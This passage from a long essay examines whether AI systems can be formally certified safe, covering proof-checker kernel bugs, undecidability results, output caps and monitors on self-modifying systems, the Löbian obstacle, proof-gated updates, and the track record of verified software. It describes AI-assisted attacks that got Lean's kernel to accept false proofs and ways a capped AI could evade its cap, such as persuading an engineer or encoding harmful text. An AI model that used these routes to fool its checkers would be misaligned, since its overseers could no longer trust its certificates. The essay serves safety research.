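Even when a proof exists, its verifier must also be verified, and so must the verifier of that verifier. Yampolskiy argued in 2016 that this chain usually ends with one person, whose workings nobody can verify. A verifier that checks itself doesn't solve the problem, because a fault could make it approve itself.

But the regress affects every program, including the noughts and crosses program that Yampolskiy accepts as verifiable and safe, so it cannot be what makes an AGI impossible to certify. He also says that probabilistic verification should be able to provide "as much assurance as we are willing to pay for". The practical question is how much assurance a good checker gives.

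Many proof assistants rely on a small checker, called the kernel, to guarantee the correctness of everything in the system. *A Survey on Theorem Provers in Formal Methods* (2019) quotes this principle, which is named after the mathematician Nicolaas de Bruijn. *Formal verification of the S-two AIR* (2026) explains that faults in the rest of the software do no harm, because the kernel will reject any invalid proof that the software produces.

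The danger is a fault in the kernel that lets it accept a proof of a false statement. Anything follows from a contradiction, so one such fault can be enough to "prove" any statement at all. *The Equational Theories Project* (2025) calls these faults rare but not unknown. The record varies a good deal:

- In Isabelle, no known kernel bug had affected a user's proof in 20 years, according to *Provably Secure Networks* (2017). The bugs that did turn up needed artificially constructed cases.
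- In Coq, users report an accepted proof of a falsehood at least once a year, according to *Touring the MetaCoq Project* (2021). The causes are generally programming errors, not the basic design.
- In Lean, version 3 had no reported kernel bugs of this kind, *Lean4Lean* says. Some crept into version 4 when its developers extended the kernel to make it faster.

Yampolskiy's 2016 paper lists as an open question whether an attack hidden in a proof could hack the verifier that examines it. By 2026 the answer was yes. One Lean release that year fixed three such faults, which OpenAI had reported after using AI to attack the kernel, and an AI agent had turned one of them into two different proofs of a falsehood, according to *Safety Is Π₁, Provability Is Σ₁*. Faults that appear only in artificial cases are not much of a threat while the people writing proofs are honest, but they matter far more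 if the proof comes from an AI that is looking for a way past the checker.

Certifiers can guard against a faulty kernel by running the same proof through several kernels written by different people, so that a false proof would have to exploit a fault in each. Coq already comes with a second checker that is partly independent of the first, as *The Trusted Computing Base of the CompCert Verified Compiler* (2022) describes. Researchers can also verify the kernel itself. They have done so for the HOL Light system, though *What does it take to certify a conversion checker?* (2025) explains why kernels for logics like those of Coq and Lean are harder to verify. The attacks also led to repairs that improved the kernel.

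### Finite machines

Turing's and Rice's theorems concern idealised computers with unlimited memory. Melo, Máximo and colleagues (2025), in *Machines that halt resolve the undecidability of artificial intelligence alignment*, propose to take advantage of the fact that real computers are finite. They accept that nobody can verify an arbitrary AI, and recommend that developers instead start with components that provably have the desired property, combine them only in ways that preserve it, and ensure that the whole system always stops.

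A typical neural network does a fixed amount of calculation for each answer, so it always stops. If its input is L bits long, an engineer could in principle test all 2ᴸ inputs, but even 1,000 bits would require far more tests than anyone could ever run. Melo and colleagues therefore suggest a "judge" function that checks each output and replaces any that fail with a harmless default, much as the motor program does with T. AI agents run a network in a loop that may never end, so Melo and colleagues would add a counter, or a penalty that rises with time, to force the agent to stop. They compare this to mortality in living things.

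Knowing that a system halts is not enough to make its other properties decidable, although Melo and colleagues write that it is. For example, a program could take a number n, run T for n steps, and output "unsafe" if T has stopped by then. This program always halts, but deciding whether it outputs "unsafe" for some n is the halting problem for T. The neural network is decidable because its input has a fixed size. A system also doesn't have to stop to be safe, since the water tank's controller runs forever and is still provably safe. The filter only needs each decision to take a finite time. Melo and colleagues do acknowledge that deciding whether a system is aligned doesn't make it aligned, and that the hardest part in practice is defining the judge.

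Gumbau Mezquita answers them with a theorem that Boris Trakhtenbrot proved in 1950, which states that no algorithm can list all the logical sentences that hold in every finite structure. A finite structure is a finite collection of things with relations between them, such as a set of computers and the links that connect them. An example of such a sentence is that if the things stand in a line, one of them is last, which is not true of the endless line of whole numbers.

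The proof again uses the halting problem. A machine's run can be written as a grid, with a row for each moment and a column for each memory cell. One sentence can state that the first row is the machine's starting position, that each later row follows from the one before by the machine's rules, and that the machine stops. Some finite grid satisfies this sentence exactly when the machine halts, so the sentence's negation holds in every finite structure exactly when the machine never halts. An algorithm that listed every sentence true in all finite structures would eventually identify every machine that never halts. Running the machines identifies those that halt, so the two methods together would solve the halting problem.

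Gumbau Mezquita grants that for any one finite structure, an exhaustive search can decide whether a system is safe. He argues that this isn't enough for an AGI, because the guarantee must cover every finite configuration the AGI might turn itself into. This argument concerns self-modification, which his preprint treats separately, along with AGIs that supervise other AGIs. A certificate for a fixed program on known hardware has to cover only that program and hardware.

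A manufacturer might even be able to get a guarantee for any number of processors. The sentence about the last thing in a line, for example, holds in every finite structure and is easy to prove. Trakhtenbrot's theorem rules out a method that finds every sentence true in all finite structures, just as Rice's theorem rules out a method that judges all programs.

### Sound, complete and tractable

He also argues that a search can be finite and still infeasible. Chess has about 10⁴⁴ positions by his count, so a perfect analysis exists, but no computer could carry it out. He generalises this into a trilemma: no verifier can be sound, complete and tractable at once. A sound and complete verifier always gives the right verdict, and a tractable one has a running time that grows no faster than some fixed power of the problem's size. A verifier with all three properties would therefore have to solve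 the hardest verification problems quickly. No algorithm can solve these problems for all finite structures together. For a single structure, the trilemma depends on the assumption that some problems that need only modest memory take an impractically long time to solve. Most computer scientists believe this, but nobody has proved it.

The trilemma concerns the worst cases, and Gumbau Mezquita notes that not every specification is intractable. In chess, for example, a bishop that starts on a light square will never stand on a dark one, because every diagonal step leads to a square of the same colour. This invariant can be proved for every possible game without searching any of them.

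Certification doesn't require all three properties. A certifier can pass only programs that come with a short, valid proof and reject all others, which makes it sound and fast but incomplete. Gumbau Mezquita discusses a version called proof-carrying code, in which the AI must attach a proof of safety before it acts. He objects that the AI could not take safe actions whose proofs are too complex.

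### What is lost if only provable designs are allowed

In theory, a ban on unprovable programs need not exclude any safe behaviour, only some ways of producing it. This holds when a filter can check the safety rule one output at a time, as with the limit on the motor's speed. A filter placed after a program that always obeys the rule, even one for which no proof exists, never changes its outputs. The combination behaves exactly like the original program, apart from a small delay, and it is easy to prove that the combination obeys the rule.

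This fails when nobody can check the rule at the moment of action. To enforce a rule against harming people, for example, the filter would have to predict each action's consequences. Engineers have to substitute a stricter rule that they can check, which also blocks some harmless actions. The motor's speed limit applies even when nobody is near the machine. That matters little for a motor, but for an AGI that gives scientific advice, a rule strict enough to exclude every dangerous answer might exclude most of the useful ones.

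The conflict that Gumbau Mezquita sees between safety and generality is therefore real, but the theorems don't show how large it is. That depends on how closely people can approximate "harmless" with rules that a machine can check. If the approximation is good, a provable AGI might be nearly as useful as an unprovable one, but otherwise developers will be under pressure to do without the proof.

Yampolskiy quotes a stronger objection from Gerwin Klein, who helped verify seL4: if a system can behave in truly unexpected ways, nobody can verify that it is safe, because nobody knows what it will do. But some properties of a system can be proved even when its behavior can't be fully predicted. A chess program can find moves that astonish grandmasters, but if it chooses only from a list of legal moves, it will never make an illegal one. The rules of chess fully determine that list, whereas nobody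 has yet written an equivalent list for actions in the world.

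## What theorems say about systems that change themselves

A certificate describes one program. When the program changes, somebody has to show that the proof also works for the new version. The water tank controller invalidated its own proof by changing only one number, its threshold. AI systems change much more than that. Developers replace their models, some systems keep learning while in use, and an AGI might rewrite its entire program.

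Some changes to a system leave a proof about it valid. The proof about the motor holds for any program T, so an engineer could replace T every hour and the speed would still never go above 10. The important questions are which parts of a system can change and whether any property worth having still holds after they change.

### The perpetual learning machine

Remmelt Ellen gives a pessimistic answer in *designing for perpetual control*. Ellen imagines a "perpetual learning machine" that keeps modifying itself in response to the world, well enough to keep running without help. If only a tiny fraction of its possible paths are safe, Ellen suggests, it will end up on an unsafe one given enough time. A perpetual motion machine fails because it loses energy to its surroundings. The learning machine would keep running, but its contact with the world would gradually weaken its tendency to run as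 intended. Engineers could add mechanisms to correct this drift, but Ellen expects complex evolutionary dynamics to defeat them.

A machine can stay safe even if only a small fraction of its possible paths are safe, as long as something blocks the unsafe steps and keeps blocking them as the machine changes. The fraction would determine how likely the machine is to stay safe if it chose its path at random. For example, only about one in 10¹⁵ of all sequences of 50 squares on a chessboard avoids the dark squares, but a bishop that starts on a light square follows such a sequence every time. Ellen comes close to this point in a footnote, asking whether it would be enough for the code most important to safety to stay stable while everything around it changes. The essay doesn't prove that it wouldn't be.

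### Can anyone predict whether safety will survive?

Gumbau Mezquita tried to supply a proof in June 2026. He represents self-modification by a transition operator, a rule that takes any program and returns the program it will turn into. Applying the rule again and again produces an endless sequence of versions. He then asks for an algorithm that can tell, for every program, whether the next change will leave its status as it was, so that a safe program stays safe and an unsafe one stays unsafe. No such algorithm exists if the rule meets three conditions:

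- The behaviour of the new version depends only on the behaviour of the old one, not on how its code is written.
- A program that never outputs anything counts as unsafe, and is still unsafe after the change.
- At least one safe program becomes unsafe.

The proof resembles the one about the floodgate. Let Q be a safe program that the change would make unsafe. We can then write a new program that first runs T and, if T stops, behaves exactly like Q. If T stops, the new program is safe before the change and unsafe after it. If T never stops, the new program never outputs anything, so it is unsafe both before and after. Anyone who could tell whether the change preserves the new program's safety status could therefore tell whether T stops.

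Gumbau Mezquita concludes that no algorithm can decide whether a program will be safe after its next change, even when the program is known to be safe today. That doesn't follow, because his proof relies on not knowing whether the program was safe to begin with. In his own example, a program is safe if it answers every input, and the transition rule changes it to answer only the input 0. Every safe program becomes unsafe, so anyone who knows that a program is safe today can predict that it will be unsafe after the change.

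His conclusion does hold for some other rules. Suppose a program is safe if it outputs 0 on input 1, and the change makes it treat input 1 as it used to treat input 2. The program's safety before the change doesn't show what it does on input 2, and predicting that for an arbitrary program means solving the halting problem.

He also concludes more broadly that an algorithm can certify lasting safety only for a system whose behaviour has stopped changing. He counts open-ended self-modification as part of what makes a system general, so it would follow that only narrow AI can be certified safe for ever. He grants that his theorem doesn't show that self-modifying systems are unsafe.

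### A system that changes for ever under a fixed cap

The broader conclusion has a simple counterexample. Suppose a system rewrites itself every hour, forever, and each new version can be any program. The only part the system can't rewrite is its last step. That step treats the current version as the motor program treats T, passing on a number from 0 to 100 and outputting 0 otherwise. The system's behaviour may never settle down, but it will never output a number above 100.

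This doesn't contradict the theorem, which applies only if some change makes a safe program unsafe. With the cap in place, no permitted change can do that. Gumbau Mezquita makes a similar point about shielding, in which a rigid monitor surrounds an AI agent. He writes that his theorem may not apply if designers restrict the permitted changes, though this reduces the system's capacity to improve itself. The cap restricts only the system's output, not what it can learn or compute, which is a response to the possible objection that a capped system is no longer fully general.

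The cap also deals with part of Yampolskiy's worry that a self-rewriting program could cheat by storing code outside itself. Where the code is stored doesn't matter as long as it can affect the world only through the cap. If the program can get around the cap, for example by using a network connection or persuading an engineer to remove it, the proof doesn't cover what happens.

Richer safety properties are harder to preserve in this way, because a filter can enforce only what it can check at the moment of output. A designer can add a counter that limits the total output in a day. But numbers from 0 to 100 can spell out any text, at one number per letter, so a later version of the system might learn to send someone instructions for making a weapon. Each number would stay within the cap, and the certificate would still be true. An invariant can therefore last through endless self-modification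 without ruling out the disasters people care about.

*AGI Agent Safety by Iteratively Improving the Utility Function* (2020) presents a more ambitious method than a cap. The method wraps a safety layer, which generalises earlier work on emergency stop buttons, around a learning system that could be an existing one or a future AGI. The paper proves that the combined agent has certain safety properties from the moment it is first switched on. This guarantee is weaker than the cap's because in some cases the layer only partially suppresses the dangerous incentive it targets.

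### AGIs that supervise other AGIs

Gumbau Mezquita argues that adding an intelligent supervisor only moves the problem, even though it might recognise the weapon instructions that a cap lets through. A supervisor weaker than the system it oversees can follow only part of that system's behaviour, and the rest can become unsafe. A supervisor strong enough to follow everything must itself be an AGI and needs its own supervisor, so however many are added, the last AGI remains uncertified. He applies this argument to several proposals for using AI to oversee AI, including debate, in which AI systems argue against each other to help a judge.

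His case against weak supervisors is strong when the supervisor relies on tests. For any finite set of test inputs, some program behaves perfectly on all of them and badly on the next one. He constructs an endless sequence of versions that do this, each passing every test as the set grows. But a verifier that reads a program's code isn't limited to a sample of its behaviour, as the proof about the water tank illustrates. A verifier also doesn't have to match an AGI's abilities if the AGI supplies the proof.

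The case against strong supervisors assumes that they keep modifying themselves in ways that could ruin them, but engineers could build a supervisor that cannot change itself. An AGI fixed in this way would be very hard to certify and might fall behind the system it supervises, but a fixed proof checker is small enough for people to examine, so it can be the only supervisor, with no other system needed to check it.

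### Changes that carry their own proofs

Proof-carrying code can apply to a system's changes as well as to its actions. The system would submit each new version of itself with a proof that the change preserves an invariant, and a gate would install the version only if the proof checker accepted it. If the first version is safe and every accepted change preserves safety, then by induction every version is safe. The gate never has to predict the effect of an arbitrary change, because the system stays as it is until the checker accepts a proof.

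*The Self-Improvement Problem* (Moser, Frolov and colleagues, 2026) examines the trade-offs of such a gate, starting with a stricter version that must always reach a verdict and must accept an update exactly when it is a real improvement. This version is impossible for the same reason that no program can decide whether every other program halts. Someone can write an update that runs the gate on itself, then behaves badly if accepted and well if rejected. A gate that makes random choices and errs at most a third of the time is also impossible. Hiding the gate's code makes the troublesome update harder to find, but the update still exists.

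A gate that accepts only proved improvements avoids this, because it can leave out an update without determining that it is bad. Moser and colleagues show that such a gate will miss infinitely many real improvements, which limits how fast a system can improve but isn't catastrophic.

The best-known design of this kind is the Gödel machine (Schmidhuber, 2003, *Gödel Machines*), a general problem solver that can rewrite any part of its own code. It starts with a routine for dealing with the world, a program that searches for proofs, and a set of axioms. The axioms describe the hardware, the environment, the machine's own program and a utility function, a formula that scores how well things go. The search program tries pairs of proposed rewrites and proofs. Once it finds a proof that making a rewrite now gives higher expected utility than carrying on unchanged, the machine makes the rewrite,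 which may replace the search program itself.

"Carrying on unchanged" includes continuing to look for something better, so a rewrite that beats it must also beat any rewrites the machine could expect to find later. Schmidhuber therefore calls each rewrite globally optimal, relative to the axioms and the initial search. He accepts that the machine must ignore any improvement it can't prove is one with the axioms, time and memory it has.

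A Gödel machine proves that a change is useful, which isn't the same as safe. If its utility function rewards something harmful, it will make itself provably better at causing harm. A designer could also require each rewrite to preserve a safety invariant. *Ethical Artificial Intelligence* (2014) argues that proofs about the environment would still be open to doubt, because they start from assumed probabilities, whereas proofs in pure mathematics don't depend on observations. If the probabilities are arbitrary, the proof is no more reliable than a statistical calculation. This is a serious problem for proofs about utility, which depends on how the world responds, but it matters much less for a limit on output, which depends only on the program and its hardware.

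### The Löbian obstacle

A machine that replaces its own proof searcher has to trust what the new one will prove. Eliezer Yudkowsky and Marcello Herreshoff showed in 2013 why this is difficult, in a paper on tiling agents. LessWrong's *tiling agents* explains that an agent tiles itself when it creates similar or slightly better versions of itself, which do the same in turn. The difficulty comes from Löb's theorem, which *Achilles Heels for AGI/ASI via Decision Theoretic Adversaries* (2020) gives for any formal system S at least as powerful as standard arithmetic:

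If S proves "if S proves X, then X is true", then S proves X.

By Löb's theorem, a system can prove the sentence "if this system proves X, then X is true" only when it can prove X anyway. This limits how far a system can trust its own proofs, though one might expect a good system to accept the sentence for every X.

The theorem follows from Gödel's result that no consistent system of this kind can prove its own consistency. Suppose S proves the sentence in quotation marks, and we add to S the assumption that X is false. The enlarged system can prove that S doesn't prove X, since otherwise X would be true. But if S doesn't prove X, adding the assumption that X is false can't cause a contradiction. The enlarged system can therefore prove its own consistency, so by Gödel's result it is inconsistent. The assumption that X is false must contradict S, which means S proves X.

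For an agent that wants to build a successor, the trouble arises as follows:

1. The agent acts only when it can prove in S that an action is safe. It wants to hand over to a faster successor that follows the same rule.
2. It can't work out in advance everything the successor will do, or it wouldn't need a successor. It knows only that the successor will have a proof in S that each of its actions is safe.
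3. To approve the successor, the agent must be able to conclude, for any action, that if S proves the action safe, then it is safe.
4. By Löb's theorem, S can prove this about an action only if S proves that the action is safe. If S could prove it about every action, S would prove that every action is safe, including opening the floodgate.
5. The agent therefore can't approve the successor by this route, although the successor reasons exactly as it does.

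The agent could approve a successor that used a weaker system if S can prove that the weaker system is reliable. But that successor could approve only one that used an even weaker system, so each generation could prove less than the one before.

Researchers have found partial solutions. According to *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* (2013), Yudkowsky and Herreshoff constructed two endless sequences of agents in which each agent can justify activating the next, and no agent's deductive power falls below a fixed level. *Löb-Safe Logics for Reflective Agents* (2024) shows that the standard logics of knowledge and belief become inconsistent for agents that can reason about their own reasoning, and offers two logics that avoid the inconsistency.

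Another possibility is to give up certainty. In *Understanding Trust*, Demski, Hsia and Rapoport (2025) credit Stuart Armstrong with observing that the obstacle doesn't apply to agents that reason with probabilities. Armstrong didn't show that such agents would preserve their properties, but Demski and colleagues sketch some basic results of that kind for agents that maximise expected utility. These results are about idealised agents and fall well short of a certificate for a real system.

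A fixed proof checker avoids most of the difficulty. If the system can't alter the checker, no version has to rely on the next version's reasoning. Each change comes with a proof about the new code, for example that all its outputs still go through the cap, and the same checker examines every proof. The belief that accepted proofs are reliable comes from people outside the system, as it does for seL4. *Paradoxes of rational agency and formal systems that verify their own soundness* similarly mentions restricting which parts of its own source code a machine may rewrite.

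The obstacle returns if the system replaces its checker with one that has stronger axioms. A checker that is only faster is no problem, because one can prove that it accepts exactly the same proofs as the old one. A checker with stronger axioms would accept new proofs, and the old axioms can't show that all of those are reliable. People would have to decide for themselves whether to trust the stronger axioms, or do without the improvements that can be verified only with them.

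### Questioning a more powerful successor

A successor might be so complex that its predecessor can't follow a full proof about it. Carlson (2021), in *Provably Safe Artificial General Intelligence via Interactive Proofs*, proposes using interactive proofs in this case. A weak verifier puts random questions to a much more powerful prover and catches a false claim with high probability. Carlson's example is a verifier who can't tell red from green and wants to know whether two wallets differ in colour. She hides them behind her back, switches them or not at random, and asks the prover whether she switched them. If the wallets look the same to him, he has an even chance of guessing right each time. His chance of fooling her for 100 rounds is 2⁻¹⁰⁰, or about one in 10³⁰.

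Humans would use such methods to examine the first generation of AGI, which would examine the second, and so on. The total chance of error can stay small, even over infinitely many generations. If the first examination takes 100 rounds and each later one takes one round more than the last, the chance of error halves with each generation, and these chances add up to 2⁻⁹⁹.

Finding a suitable question is much harder. The wallet test works because a false claim has an even chance of exposure in every round. Carlson also suggests choosing behaviours at random and checking whether each follows from the system's rules, but a system with one harmful behaviour in a trillion would almost certainly pass. A more promising suggestion is to compare an AGI's ethics module with a stored reference copy, using a method that is very likely to expose any difference in what the two compute. This works for programs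 of a restricted form. It can show that the module hasn't changed, but not that it was originally right. Carlson calls the whole induction a "weak proof" because the field has no precise definition of safety.

### Benchmarks in place of proofs

Some developers of self-improving systems have given up on proof. Jenny Zhang and colleagues introduced the Darwin Gödel Machine in 2025. It is named after Schmidhuber's design and, like it, rewrites its own code, but it tests changes on programming benchmarks instead of proving that they are useful.

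Moser and colleagues show how a gate based on benchmarks can go wrong even if nothing in the system is trying to deceive it. On a benchmark of ten tasks with a time limit, the first version of a program might solve all ten, but too slowly to score. The next version solves one quickly and eight slowly, and fails the last. Its score rises from 0 to 1, while the number of tasks it can solve at all falls from ten to nine. After five such updates, each correctly approved by the gate because it raised the score, the program scores 5 and can solve only five tasks.

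This is a constructed example, not a real failure. Because a longer time limit would reveal the loss, Moser and colleagues recommend periodically repeating the evaluation with a larger budget. The same drift could affect safety if each update did better on the safety tests but worse in situations they left out.

### Certifying each new version

Even if nobody can show in advance that a system will stay safe through every change, certifiers can still check each new version. Gumbau Mezquita objects that checking takes time. If the new version starts work at once, it may do damage before it is certified, and if the system halts until the check is finished, nobody can use it in the meantime. He adds that certifying each version in turn never certifies lasting safety.

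But the old version can keep working while the verifier examines the new one. Then no uncertified version ever acts, though improvements arrive later. Suppose a proof takes a week and the system produces an improvement every hour. It could combine each week's 168 improvements into one new version and prove that version safe. The chain of certificates also provides more assurance than he allows, because if the gate works, every version that ever runs will have a certificate, even though nobody knows what the system will become.

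Waiting for a new version to be verified is safe only while the old version is safe. If attackers find a way to exploit the old one, the developers must choose between a version they know is faulty and one nobody has verified. Developers whose rivals install every improvement immediately will also be tempted to skip the wait. A system that learns from each conversation changes far too often for every change to get its own proof. Its certificate would have to cover everything it might learn, as the cap does, or what it learns would have to be held back until the next approved version.

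Statistical checks require fewer resources, but their errors accumulate. Gumbau Mezquita thinks current industry practice is closest to a cycle in which developers certify a system with 99.9 per cent confidence, allow one change and then certify it again. Each version has its own chance of a fatal flaw, so the chance that at least one version has such a flaw grows with every cycle.

Doubt doesn't accumulate in this way if one fixed checker checks every version's proof against one fixed specification, because an error in either would be the same for every version. This is the single guarantee for all future versions that Yampolskiy demands, and its weak point is the fixed specification. A version that has learned to design viruses may need a rule that nobody thought to write for earlier versions, and each new rule brings a new chance of error.

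## How formally verified software has fared in use

Engineers have used formally verified software for more than fifteen years, in compilers, test aircraft and encryption libraries. None of it is nearly as complex as an AGI would be. But its record offers evidence, which arithmetic and theorems can't, of how often proofs turn out to be wrong in practice and what has gone wrong when verified systems failed.

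### seL4 since 2009

The best-documented case is the seL4 kernel. In *seL4*, Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009) connected three descriptions of the kernel: an abstract specification of what it should do, a detailed design, and the C code. They proved that the C code does only what the design allows, and that the design allows only what the specification allows. Most of the work went into invariants. The kernel needed more than 150, compared with one for the water tank, and most of them depend on one another.

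Trustworthy Systems says the proof is 200,000 lines long, or about 3,500 printed pages, and covers 7,500 lines of C. The proof did not cover another 1,200 lines of C that start the machine, or 600 lines of assembly code. Designing and writing the kernel took a little over two person-years, and proving it correct took about 20. Nine of those 20 went into general tools and research, and Klein and colleagues expected the proof of a similar kernel to take about six.

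Before the team began to verify the kernel's C code in earnest, student projects and work on a version for another processor had turned up 16 defects in it. Verification turned up 144 more. Most were typing mistakes, misreadings of the specification or places that someone had forgotten to update. In one, the code checked for a different value from the one the hardware used to signal that no interrupt was waiting. Many of these errors could have crashed the kernel or let an attacker in.

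The kernel has changed since then, and the team has to repair the proof when verified code changes. The effort depends less on the size of a change than on how many invariants it disturbs. A new system call that bundled several existing ones took a day to write and less than a week to verify. A faster way of replying to messages amounted to less than 5 per cent of the code, but it broke invariants throughout the kernel, and verifying the kernel again took about a person-year, or 17 per cent of the original effort. By 2017 the proof had reached about 480,000 lines for some 10,000 lines of C (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, 2017, *The HACMS program*). seL4's record therefore covers a series of programs, each with its own proof, much like the versions that pass through a gate for verified updates.

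The seL4 project reports that nobody has found the verified kernel code departing from its specification in more than fifteen years of use since 2009, even with hundreds of tests for every change. Over the same period, people found defects in unverified versions of the kernel, such as the multicore ones. They also found small defects in each unproved part of the verified versions: the assumptions about hardware and compilers, and the start-up code.

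By its own count, the seL4 project has found zero defects in the kernel's verified code. That count excludes kernel failures caused by wrong assumptions about the hardware, which the project records as defects in the assumptions. It would also exclude specification mistakes, since the code would still match the specification. The count is therefore good evidence that the proof is valid, but weaker evidence that a machine running seL4 is safe.

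### Attackers with the source code

HACMS, a programme run by the US defence research agency DARPA, applied formal methods to whole vehicles, including cars, a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter with room for two pilots. First, professional attackers known as the Red Team spent six weeks with the original vehicles, their documents and their source code, and found serious weaknesses in every vehicle. They could take over the quadcopter in flight by telling it to ignore its operator and then crashing the operator's computer.

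The researchers rebuilt the quadcopter with about 80,000 lines of new code, much of it in languages that rule out common memory errors. They proved, among other things, that the quadcopter discards any message that is malformed or lacks valid credentials. The Red Team had another six weeks and all the source code but could not break in by radio.

The next round more closely resembled the problem of containing an AI. The researchers added an unverified camera application running on Linux and used seL4 to separate it from the critical software. They then gave the Red Team full control of the Linux side, where it could run any code, just as T could be any program in the motor example. The Red Team destroyed the camera application during one flight, but in six weeks it never escaped the Linux partition or disrupted the flying. In the final round, the helicopter stayed inside its permitted zone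 even when a disloyal mechanic loaded malware or a new camera arrived with malware installed.

The rules helped the defenders in some respects. Fisher and colleagues explain that the programme assumed the hardware was correct and excluded attacks on it, and that jamming could still stop messages from reaching the quadcopter. A permitted zone is also easy to define, since a monitor only has to compare coordinates. An AGI that gives people advice could also persuade them, which the software on the Linux side had no opportunity to do.

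### Bugs next to the proof

Other researchers have looked for bugs in verified software. In *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) generated random C programs, compiled each with several compilers and compared the results. If one compiler's version gives a different answer from the others, that compiler probably has a bug. In three years they reported more than 325 bugs to the developers of eleven compilers. Every compiler they tested sometimes produced wrong machine code without warning.

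One of the eleven was CompCert, which comes with a proof that the machine code it produces behaves as the source code requires. Six of its bugs were in the front end, the part that first processes the source code, which had no proof at the time. In one case CompCert got a comparison wrong because it treated −1 as a very large positive number. Two more came from CompCert's model of the PowerPC processor, which omitted a limit on the size of a number in one instruction.

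Yang and colleagues found no wrong-code bugs in CompCert's verified optimising stages. In the corresponding parts of GCC and LLVM, the two compilers they tested most, they found 49 and 75 bugs of all kinds. Those compilers attempt far more optimisations, so the comparison somewhat overstates CompCert's advantage. After CompCert's main developer extended the proof to more of the front end, the researchers found no wrong-code bugs anywhere in the newest version, though they had by then spent about six years of processor time testing CompCert.

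Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017), in *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, found a similar pattern in software that keeps copies of the same data on several computers. They spent more than eight months on three verified research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar, and found 16 bugs:

- Eleven were in the shim layer, the code that connects the verified program to the network and the disk.
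- Three were in the verification tools.
- Two were in specifications.

None of the bugs were in the protocols that keep the copies consistent, which often contain bugs in unverified systems. The mistakes in the shim layer were more ordinary. Verdi erased its old backup before safely writing the new one, so a crash between the two steps lost the data. Chapar worked correctly only if the network never delivered the same packet twice. Nine of the eleven shim bugs could crash or hang a server. IronFleet, which had the fewest unverified components, had no shim bugs.

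kirancodes.me's *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* describes an attack on lean-zip, a file-compression library that AI agents wrote and proved correct in Lean. An agent running Anthropic's Claude, which had not been told the code was verified, ran nearly 106 million tests in about 19 hours and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it found that a 156-byte file could make the program run out of memory, because the unverified code that reads archive headers accepted a false file size.

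The result is a weaker test of the proof than it appears from the number of runs. One of the library's main theorems is that decompressing a compressed file gives back the original, for any file under a gigabyte. But the agent mostly looked for memory errors, which the Lean language largely prevents even in programs with no such theorem.

### What the models left out

Developers could fix many of these bugs by extending the proof to the surrounding code, but that doesn't help if the specification omits something. Fonseca and colleagues changed seven lines to disable the code that stops IronFleet from carrying out a request twice. In a payment system, a repeated request could charge a customer twice. The altered program still passed verification because the specification did not require this protection. IronFleet's developers replied that they had known about the gap and did not regard the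 protection as part of the property they had set out to prove.

A crash in Verdi came even closer to a failure of proved code. When one server fell more than 500,000 requests behind, the leading server built a list of the entries that server had missed, using a function that calls itself once for each entry. The function ran out of stack memory and crashed the leading server. Fonseca and colleagues count this among the shim bugs, but a tool had generated the function directly from verified code. The proof didn't cover how much memory the function would need.

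Wi-Fi supplied a more serious example. Under WPA2, the standard that protected most wireless networks, a device and an access point exchange four messages to agree on an encryption key. Changhua He and colleagues published a proof in 2005 that this handshake was secure. In 2017 Mathy Vanhoef and Frank Piessens showed how to attack it anyway:

1. The device receives the third message, installs the key and starts numbering its packets.
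2. The attacker blocks the device's reply, so the access point sends the third message again.
3. The device installs the same key again and restarts the numbering.
4. The device now encrypts new packets with a key and number it has already used, which can let the attacker decrypt them.

The attacker never learns the key, so the theorem that the key stays secret is still true. The proof did not model when or how often a device installs the key.

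Spectre, a family of processor flaws that researchers disclosed in January 2018, exposed a similar gap in models of hardware. To save time, modern processors predict what a program will do next and work ahead. If the prediction is wrong, the processor discards the results, but traces remain in its cache, a small, fast memory. By timing later operations, an attacker can sometimes reconstruct secret data from those traces. The processors still produced correct results under their published rules, which don't cover timing. Klein and colleagues' 2009 model left out the effects of caches, and seL4's later proof of confidentiality does not cover leaks through timing. seL4 could therefore meet its specification while data leaked between programs it was meant to keep apart.

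### Faults in the tools

A fault in a verification tool can be worse than a gap in one specification, because it may affect every proof made with the tool. Two of the bugs that Fonseca and colleagues found in IronFleet's verification tools could cause the tools to pass incorrect programs.

The tests on lean-zip also revealed a bug in the Lean runtime, the C++ code that compiled Lean programs rely on. When a program requested an array of nearly 2⁶⁴ bytes, the runtime added 24 bytes for its own use. The total was too large for the machine to represent, so it wrapped around to a small number. The runtime then reserved far too little memory, and the program could write past the end of it. According to kirancodes.me, every version of Lean 4 up to that time had the bug.

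Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) describes another Lean bug, which the security firm found while using OpenAI's GPT-5.6 to develop a code-review method. In Lean's logic, taking one byte from a position far beyond the end of a text gives an empty result, but the compiled code returned the whole text. Lean allows users to settle a step in a proof by running compiled code, so the firm could prove that the same result was both empty and not empty. From that contradiction it "proved" Fermat's Last Theorem in a few lines. The proof checker worked correctly, and users can run a standard command to see whether a proof relies on compiled code.

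Lean's checker also had faults. The release notes of Lean (2026) for 22 July describe one that Patrick Hulin found with the help of GPT-5.6 Sol. An attacker could exploit it only by running a malicious program in the same process as the checker, and such a program could already cheat in simpler ways. A more serious fault came to light three days later. Tildes' *Postmortem for Lean kernel soundness bug #14576* recounts that Ramana Kumar published an AI-assisted "disproof" of the Collatz conjecture, an unsolved problem in arithmetic, and that Lean accepted it. The same fault could make comparator, the tool that Lean's developers recommend for checking proofs from people who may be dishonest, accept a false proof.

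The usual safeguard is a second checker, and one called nanoda did not have this fault. But nanoda had a different fault, and Kumar showed that a single proof could exploit both faults, according to the Lean notes. A second checker is therefore much better protection against accidents than against an opponent who can study both checkers. Lean's developers released a fix for Lean's fault an hour after receiving the report. That is quick enough for mathematicians, who can recheck their proofs, but it may be too late if an AGI has already acted on a false certificate.

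### Where the failures lay

The most direct challenge to the record of verified code is a dispute over cryptographic software. *Verification Theatre* (Kobeissi, 2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two encryption libraries from the company Cryspen. Nine were in unverified code, including one that prevented part of the messaging app Signal's encryption from decrypting data. Cryspen acknowledges in *The strengths and limits of formal verification* that it has not yet verified all of libcrux. It also wrote that nobody had so far found a bug in the verified code, a statement quoted in Symbolic Software's *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026).

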